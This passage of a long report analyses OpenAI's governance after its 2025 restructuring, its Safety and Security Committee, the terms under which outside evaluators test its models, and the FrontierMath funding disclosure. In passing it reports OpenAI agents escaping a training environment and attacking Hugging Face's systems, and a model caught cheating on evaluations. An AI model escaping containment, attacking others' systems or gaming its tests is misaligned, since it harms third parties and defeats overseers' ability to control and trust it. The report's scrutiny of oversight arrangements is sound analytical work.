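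OpenAI is now well above that level. In late 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). With the invented figures, the cap would leave the nonprofit with $1.05 trillion, while a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. Outsiders can't make the real comparison because OpenAI wasn't transparent about how large its investors' claims were.

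The break-even point also rises each time a company raises capped money. Another $20 billion with a cap of ten times would add $200 billion to investors' claims, and the company would then have to be worth about $540 billion before the nonprofit received more under the cap than from a 26% stake. New investment also weakens a fixed stake, because new shares dilute it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced $122 billion in new investment at a valuation of $852 billion. A round of that size would cut a 26% stake to about 22% unless the nonprofit also bought shares or had protection against dilution.

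As a side effect, the cap gave the nonprofit a financial reason to gamble. Under the cap, a company certain to be worth $500 billion would be worth $300 billion to the nonprofit, while one with an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing would be worth $400 billion on average. With a 26% stake instead, the nonprofit's average share would be $130 billion in either case. The cap's incentive was awkward for a charity that is supposed to be careful with a dangerous technology, although its directors were also supposed to put the mission ahead of the nonprofit's income.

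A high cap also does little to reduce investors' desire for growth. An investor who has doubled their money and could still earn 50 times more wants growth about as much as an ordinary shareholder.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors used their legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by then, but it had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

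Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Many employees were about to sell some of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would have failed if the company had collapsed. They had these stakes because OpenAI had created a for-profit company in 2019. The legal form that let the board dismiss Altman without asking investors therefore also gave the staff a strong financial reason to resist his dismissal. A charity's employees would have had much less to lose. Money may not have been the staff's main motive, since many of them trusted Altman and the board explained itself badly.

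Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors also pressed for it. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. In 2025, a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could have shrunk by up to half if OpenAI had missed a year-end deadline.

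### The December 2024 plan

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with no control, and would fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, told 80,000 Hours he was struck that the list left out AI safety.

A purely commercial company could have made such a change with its shareholders' consent, but OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated as a charity, and California, where it had assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI's intentions first became known. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta of California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition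 for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

OpenAI had dropped the most disputed part of the plan and agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control by the time it sent that letter in May. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This is the state's account of its own success, but the timing is consistent with it.

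### The settlement of October 2025

Neither state formally approved the conversion. Each attorney general agreed not to object in return for a set of promises. The fullest list is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that neither side can end alone. Under the deal the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept:

- special Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors;
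- a veto over changes to the company's stated mission, a sale of the company or its major assets, and most new shares that carry a vote on directors;
- free use of the company's research, models and staff when it reasonably needs them, with the Foundation's board having the final say if the two disagree;
- a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years.

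80,000 Hours reports the stake and the right to more shares, but the memorandum doesn't mention either. The Foundation can also remove the company's directors. Two-thirds of the other shareholders can do the same, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

PBC directors normally balance profit against other interests. On "safety and security issues", OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the directors can't weigh the revenue they would lose by holding it back. The rule doesn't cover a decision about whether to charge poor countries less, so the directors can balance the mission against profit there, even though the decision affects how far AI "benefits all of humanity".

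The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a safety issue. A plan to double the speed of AI research inside the company might be a safety issue or an ordinary business decision, and the directors must follow a different rule in each case.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's strongest tool is its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must show that contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

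The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the Foundation's board. He can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. When Whitmer gave his interview in November 2025, the committee had three other members, all part-time, and no permanent staff. Whitmer worried that four volunteers would find it hard to block a product worth billions of dollars.

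He was probably right to stress staff. A committee can't judge a disputed test result without people who understand how the company ran the test. The Foundation can borrow the company's employees for this, but they would be assessing their own managers' work. Given the size of its stake, the Foundation could afford its own staff.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control, mission or Class N shares, or to moving either organization's headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

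Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control. A court would then have to decide whether the directors had served the mission by doing so.

A few terms look weak. The company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to the mission, but the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers teach it.

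### What the nonprofit gave up

Before October 2025, the nonprofit could overrule the company on anything. Now it can directly overrule the company only on safety and security. On other matters, it has to act through its choice of directors and its veto over major changes. It also gave up the unlimited upside shown in the worked example.

Whitmer thinks the worst loss was the nonprofit's claim on AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI, and the nonprofit would have governed the technology for the public. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reaches AGI and this is verified, according to Fortune (2025).

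This deal was clearly worse for the nonprofit than the 2019 terms as OpenAI wrote them, but far better than the December 2024 plan, which would have left it with perhaps 10% to 20% of the shares and no control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the deal a substantial improvement on that plan but still "inherently contrary" to the charity's mission.

By November 2023, however, the 2019 terms had stopped working as written. The board had full legal control, but the one time it used that control, to dismiss Altman, it lost most of its members within a week. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal was arguably an attempt to do that, and its failure supports Weissman's conclusion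 better than a lack of attempts would. The 2025 deal gives the Foundation narrower powers, but an attorney general can now go to court to enforce specific written promises, which may prove more useful than broad powers that no one is willing to use.

### Critics' report card after one year

A year after the deal, a group of critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which says OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but did not fulfill their purpose. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Two finance executives who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both.

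The overlap matters because the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company. If the Foundation's board had to vote on removing the company's directors, most of those voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. But shared directors know the business better than outsiders would, and a board that knew little about OpenAI would struggle to supervise it. A board with five or six members who weren't also company directors could have had both insiders' and outsiders' knowledge.

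The deal required a second director who serves only the Foundation. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led AI safety work for the US government. The critics suspect the appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI was then facing an uproar over its safety practices. But Whitmer had said a year earlier that the test would be whether the new member was a real safety expert, and Christiano easily passes. Even a director chosen partly for appearances can read internal documents and object. His main limitation is that he has one vote in 11.

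The two states' conditions are worded slightly differently. Delaware asked for two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter satisfy that. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" in addition to Kolter. If "current" meant someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, a newcomer wouldn't count. The critics don't make this argument and accept that OpenAI complied.

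They also list business deals with companies in which OpenAI's leaders own shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the settlement, while Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. D'Angelo was also on the Safety and Security Committee when Whitmer gave his interview. These conflicts of interest make it harder to accept on trust the company board's judgment about who is independent, though they don't prove that OpenAI paid too much.

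### Safety teams and the Hugging Face attack

The report card is more critical of OpenAI on safety. It says OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and has "dismantled safety teams since".

The first charge is weaker than it sounds. The main sentence of the 2020 certificate didn't contain the word "safely" either, and the next sentence mentioned safe development as something the nonprofit might also support. According to the memorandum, the certificate's mission would stay the same. Changing the wording of a summary is a bad sign, but the company's directors still have to follow the charter's rule on safety.

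The timing of the second charge is also wrong. The report card names four teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, when the nonprofit still had full control of the company, so the 2025 restructuring can't have caused those closures. Dissolving a team doesn't show how many people still do its work, because a company can move its members to other groups. The number of safety staff and the computing power they receive would be much better evidence.

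The most serious event of the year came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report card, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team just before. California's attorney general is now investigating.

The committee's power to stop a release couldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents were still in training. But the committee also has authority over how the company develops models, so it could have demanded stronger barriers around the training environment. Learning what the committee knew and asked for before July would help a great deal in judging whether the new structure works.

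### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's leaders argue that its structure exists for times like these. In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking the company public that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said the company had put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" so it could make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. He also said that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of ability.

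A delayed share sale is only weak evidence for this. Ma also reports that OpenAI had been leaning toward a delay since June, when the main consideration was how the stock market had received SpaceX, whose shares jumped after listing and then fell quickly. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Altman had announced the delay just after a competitor's record-breaking offering. A model that OpenAI held back at the committee's request, at a known cost in revenue, would be better evidence still.

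### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because Musk had filed too late. The jury took about two hours to decide and didn't rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026).

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the three-year limit defeated both claims before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors therefore never decided whether Microsoft had helped with a breach or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and told the court she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune reports. Musk vowed to appeal, according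 to PBS.

The case leaves open whether a charity can lawfully move its main work into a company with private investors on the terms OpenAI used. A donor who watches a charity change for years may lose the right to sue before the change is complete, and OpenAI's other founders said that Musk had known of their plans all along. Written conditions on a gift, with a date for reviewing them, would help donors.

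### The planned share offering

OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at the time at $852 billion. In November, Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On December 1, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was aiming for the first half of that year.

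OpenAI needs the money. Radar Digital, which summarizes the Financial Times report, says the company had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had received about $11 billion.

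A public offering wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control, because the right to appoint directors comes with the Class N shares. An offering also isn't among the events that require 21 days' notice to California. But public investors would add pressure for profits, and a company with losses this large can't easily ignore investors when it will need more money from them.

Listing OpenAI's shares could make the mission easier to enforce in one way. Whitmer thinks a shareholder lawsuit accusing OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety now has a better chance because the charter contains the safety rule. A listing would also lower the stake needed to bring such a lawsuit, from 2% of the company (about $25 billion in stock) to $2 million. A few concerned investors or former employees could reach that together.

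### What the form changed, and what competition explains

OpenAI has become much less open since 2015, when it promised to share its research widely. The change began before OpenAI had investors. In February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company, it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. By 2023 it was keeping GPT-4's size and design secret, citing competition as one reason.

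A charity that kept most of its research private for commercial reasons would have had trouble with the tax rules on publication, so OpenAI's capped-profit company made secrecy legally easier. But legal form doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted secrecy, and business strategy seems to be a better predictor of openness. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has also kept its main models closed, while Meta, an ordinary corporation, let anyone download its Llama models for years.

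Competition probably explains much of the pressure on safety staff as well. A developer, whether a PBC or a conventional company, risks losing customers and researchers to a faster rival if it spends months on extra tests. But OpenAI's legal form did affect what departing staff could say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked them to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. This gave anyone with most of their savings in OpenAI a strong reason to keep quiet about safety problems. A charity could have asked for the same promise, but it would have had no equity to threaten to take away. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public and said it had never taken anyone's equity.

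The 2025 conversion changed little about OpenAI's political activity, because the company could already lobby without limit. Its positions have varied under both legal forms. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, as did Google and Meta, which have no nonprofit parent. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53, a later state law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The attack and the public reaction to it are more likely causes of that request than OpenAI's legal form.

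OpenAI's parent charity made the most difference when the company tried to remove it, because petitioners could write to an official who had the power to demand changes. xAI had no parent charity, so it could drop its public purpose in 2024 without a review or any payment to the public.

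## Access, payment and publication terms with AI companies

Outside researchers can test an AI model once its developer has released it. To study an unreleased model, they generally need the developer's permission, which comes with a contract that can set what they see, whether they are paid and what they may publish. A charity has to negotiate these terms just as a for-profit evaluator does.

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Until recently, evaluators often got only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can cause serious harm while only its developer is using it, as in the Hugging Face attack, which happened during training. Much of the risk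 also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

After details of the attack emerged, Anthropic said it would let evaluators work inside the company. On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, which it calls embedded assessors.

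### The four assessors at OpenAI

METR and Transluce are charities, while Apollo Research and Goodfire are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Transluce studies how AI models behave and builds tools for doing so. The table compares the four organizations' terms with AI companies.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Charity | PBC | PBC |
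| Payment | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Probably paid, given its usual policy | Unclear |
| Length | Unclear; two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear |
| Access | Model versions, test results and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training |
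| What OpenAI can remove from reports | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Confidential information |
| Publishing about internal-only models | Unclear | Not allowed | Plans to report on OpenAI's internal use of models, subject to redaction | Unclear |
| Main audience | The public, governments and AI companies | The public and OpenAI | The public | OpenAI's researchers |

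*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each group's work. METR, which has the most freedom to choose its own questions, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It sets its own priorities within that run and can repeat or change its experiments. Apollo will examine four specific claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if it tried.

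Goodfire's main task, by contrast, is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire would normally charge for it. Its help could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders much less information than a report written for them.

OpenAI must also approve each member of the assessment team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle trade secrets. But a company could use "conflict of interest" to exclude a researcher who had criticized it, and outsiders would find out only if the evaluator reported the rejection.

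### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one.

Suppose an assessor on these terms finds that a released model lies about its test results in 3% of cases, while a newer internal model does so in 8%. The assessor could publish the first figure but not the second. Its report would be accurate, but readers could easily think OpenAI's models lied less often than they did, or that the problem wasn't getting worse. The restriction affects the most worrying models most, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

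Transluce has some protection against this. It will give an unredacted version of its findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. In the invented example, the committee would see the 8% figure, but legislators, customers and other researchers wouldn't.

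Apollo's terms give it a similar right to explain what is missing. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects their ability to judge that conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. This right only partly substitutes for the evidence, because a reader who learns that the main support for a finding was removed at OpenAI's request knows to be careful but can't check whether the finding is correct.

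Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether some true statements from its own staff reach the public.

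OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This was one of seven principles for outside assessors that it released in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies time to repair a flaw before publishing it. A delay makes sense if publishing a weakness would help attackers use it, but less sense if the finding is that a company's safety claims are wrong, because people may be relying on those claims in the meantime.

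### Access to staff and the dispute over Apollo's scope

None of the four agreements gives evaluators the access of an ordinary employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

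This last rule could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, because someone who thinks managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to raise it if managers will learn about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Staff may have become more cautious after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, a month earlier. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not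 about safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account is right, an employee who read about the case would have a reason to check with a manager before answering an evaluator's questions.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public about what Apollo could examine. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, Meinke's counterpart at OpenAI, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI planned to give Apollo. He also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

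The two statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of training and add more later, while Apollo may have thought the November announcement had already settled the scope. For the first stage, that announcement promised access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. Nightingale argues that the access on offer falls short of this and is too little to assess the four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

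If Apollo examined only one part of one model's training, it could perhaps offer some evidence on whether that part rewarded bad behavior, but not on whether OpenAI's models had tried to undermine their controls during internal use, which is another of the four claims. An evaluator in this position can narrow its conclusions, keep negotiating or leave. Apollo can also make the problem public, as Meinke did, because it has the right to explain its working conditions.

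### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month before OpenAI announced its agreements. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff have employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not similar authority. A bank examiner's agency can order a bank to change its practices and fine it for not complying. METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, though that would bring a lot of bad publicity.

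In its first results under these terms, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration, so Anthropic's redaction right didn't prevent direct criticism. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Even if that is a good reason for secrecy, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and redactions described as "narrow" can remove most of the support for a conclusion.

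### METR's earlier agreement with OpenAI

METR worked under weaker terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR said that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

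In practice, METR said, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. The report supports this to some extent, because it included some embarrassing findings, such as that METR had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. But a company has little reason to block a report that mostly reassures readers, as this one did. It might not keep to an informal understanding when the evaluator most needs it to, such as when a report says that a model is too dangerous to release.

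METR had used a similar process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies. It first wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. This allowed METR to study the companies' most capable internal models, including ones it might never have seen if it had insisted on publishing everything.

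### How access limits what evaluators can say elsewhere

Access can also restrict what an evaluator's staff say outside their reports. METR said in February 2026 that, under its confidentiality policy, staff should not base comments about AI developers on non-public information. They can make specific points that public evidence supports, such as that one developer's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. METR asks them to make sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no other company comes close to a certain capability, only in official communications.

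If METR staff regularly denied having access to particular models, their silence about another would suggest they had access to it. METR therefore uses animal codenames for unreleased models and lets only the researchers testing each one see its answers. It also trains new staff with mock questions.

These rules make METR a safer partner for AI companies but probably a more cautious public critic. Suppose a METR researcher learns inside a company that its safeguards are poor, and a journalist then asks whether the company is careless. The researcher could discuss only what is already public, and might say nothing in case the answer seemed to draw on secret information. A campaigning group has no secrets to protect, but it also knows much less about what happens inside the company.

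This restriction would apply equally to a charity, a 501(c)(4) or a company that accepted the same information, and it is separate from a charity's lobbying allowance. A group that wants to do both evaluation and campaigning could put them in separate organizations that share no staff or files. That would be a stricter separation than tax law requires between a charity and its advocacy affiliate.

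### Whether AI companies should pay their evaluators

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses gifts from frontier AI companies' employees and gifts made at those employees' direction, which presumably rules out grants they recommend from donor-advised funds. METR says independent funding has been crucial to choosing its research and that it discloses any conflicts it can't avoid.

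Apollo takes the opposite view. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in larger, well-established industries. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, under conditions meant to protect its judgment:

- its pay can't depend on the outcome of the work;
- it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate;
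- staff with a financial interest in an organization can't take part in evaluating it;
- it refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The strongest reason to charge AI companies for evaluations is the cost of the work. If a researcher costs $30,000 a month in pay and overhead, six researchers working for four months cost $720,000. A charity that does this work for free has to raise the money from donors, who in effect subsidize one of the world's most valuable companies. If companies paid fees, the number of evaluations could grow with demand instead of with donations.

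A fee can influence an evaluator even if it doesn't depend on a particular result. A company that pays for an assessment every year may not rehire an evaluator that publishes harsh findings. Apollo's rules don't remove that pressure, which grows with the share of the evaluator's income that comes from one client. An evaluator with 20 clients could withstand losing one, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

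An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still face pressure from them. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Suppose an evaluator with a $15 million budget receives tokens from one developer that would cost $3 million at the public price. Replacing them at that price would take a fifth of its budget. METR gets tokens from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it depends less on any one of them. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere, and a company can withdraw that access whether or not it pays the evaluator.

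METR's policy is still safer for credibility, because no one can say that a developer bought its conclusions. But it probably can't work for every evaluator, since donors are unlikely to pay for every assessment if governments or companies want dozens a year. Fees paid through a government body or an industry-wide fund would cover the work without making each evaluator depend on the company it is judging, though whoever ran the fund would also need to be independent.

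### Legal form and bargaining power

The differences between these agreements don't closely follow legal form. METR, a charity, has employee-like access at Anthropic but a narrower assignment at OpenAI. Apollo and Goodfire are both public benefit corporations working with OpenAI, but Apollo plans two public reports, while Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Legal form does not seem to determine whether an organization charges AI companies. The two charities work for free and Apollo generally charges, but Apollo published its payment policy in November 2025, when it was still a sponsored project. Epoch AI, a charity, also charges AI companies for its work, which charity law allows within limits.

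Legal form matters more over time, because a series of contracts that barred publication could eventually endanger a charity's tax exemption but wouldn't affect a public benefit corporation's legal status. Transluce's terms look fairly safe because it can publish about released models and takes no payment. Apollo's policy is to start each project at its highest level of secrecy and require a reason to make it more open. A charity that relied on publication to qualify as scientific would find that policy harder to defend.

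Bargaining power seems to explain more of the differences. An evaluator has more leverage if the company needs its approval and can't easily replace it. METR's reputation probably helped it with Anthropic, which wanted to show after the Hugging Face attack that it took outside scrutiny seriously. OpenAI had made a public promise, so evaluators could embarrass it by pointing out that it was offering less than it had promised. But an evaluator has less leverage if it hopes for better access later. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI hasn't settled the details. Transluce therefore has some reason to avoid a fight during the first six weeks, even though it isn't being paid.

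Apollo publicly criticized OpenAI within weeks of announcing the pilot, even though it has investors, hopes to sell monitoring tools to companies like OpenAI and is probably being paid. This is mild evidence against the idea that for-profit evaluators will keep quiet to protect their income. Apollo may value its reputation for independence more than one contract, but that could change if OpenAI became a large customer for its software.

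### FrontierMath and the late disclosure of OpenAI's funding

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished math problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians to test AI models. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch AI didn't say so when it announced the set in November 2024. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models.

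Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, a serious concern because a model could pass the test by memorizing the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the LessWrong forum in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, and Epoch AI was preparing a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

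There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. That version differed from the one tested in December, and OpenAI may have used far more computing power in its own test, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But the gap between Epoch AI's score and OpenAI's shows why it matters who runs a test and under what conditions.

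The secrecy was a bigger problem than the funding itself. A developer can reasonably pay for a hard test, and a charity can use that money to build one. But because of the secrecy, mathematicians couldn't choose whether to help OpenAI, and readers couldn't take OpenAI's access into account when they saw the score. A charity's tax return wouldn't have solved this, because it doesn't have to name customers.

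Epoch AI now lists its work for companies on its website, including the original FrontierMath contract and two OpenAI projects in 2026, one to audit FrontierMath's data and the other to build a checker for a related set of unsolved problems. It has also committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It has found other funders for FrontierMath, including Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark.

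The new policy addresses the main failure, but gaps remain. Epoch AI gives amounts for most of its large donations but not for its company contracts, and it may leave out contracts under $30,000, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from AI companies. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI argues that gains from these stocks would pay for more of its work in a future where that work matters most. The investments, which it discloses, give it a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

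### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments the companies made in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor before it knows what the audit should cover.

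OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. But each of the four assessors studies a limited question on terms it negotiated with OpenAI. By contrast, an auditor normally checks a whole set of claims against a standard that neither side wrote, then gives an opinion that readers can compare with its opinions of other companies.

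If AI companies pay for their own audits, for-profit evaluators could have an advantage. METR refuses payment for risk assessments, which would probably keep it out of a paid auditing role unless the money came through an intermediary. Accounting firms and public benefit corporations like Apollo don't face this obstacle.

Financial auditing shows how the law can protect independence even when the client pays. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work it did for the company. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year, and in 2002 Congress responded with stricter rules for the auditors of listed companies. An auditor can't own shares in its client, accept a fee that depends on the result or provide most kinds of consulting alongside the audit. A committee of the client's independent directors hires and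 supervises the auditor, so executives can't easily punish it for reporting bad news.

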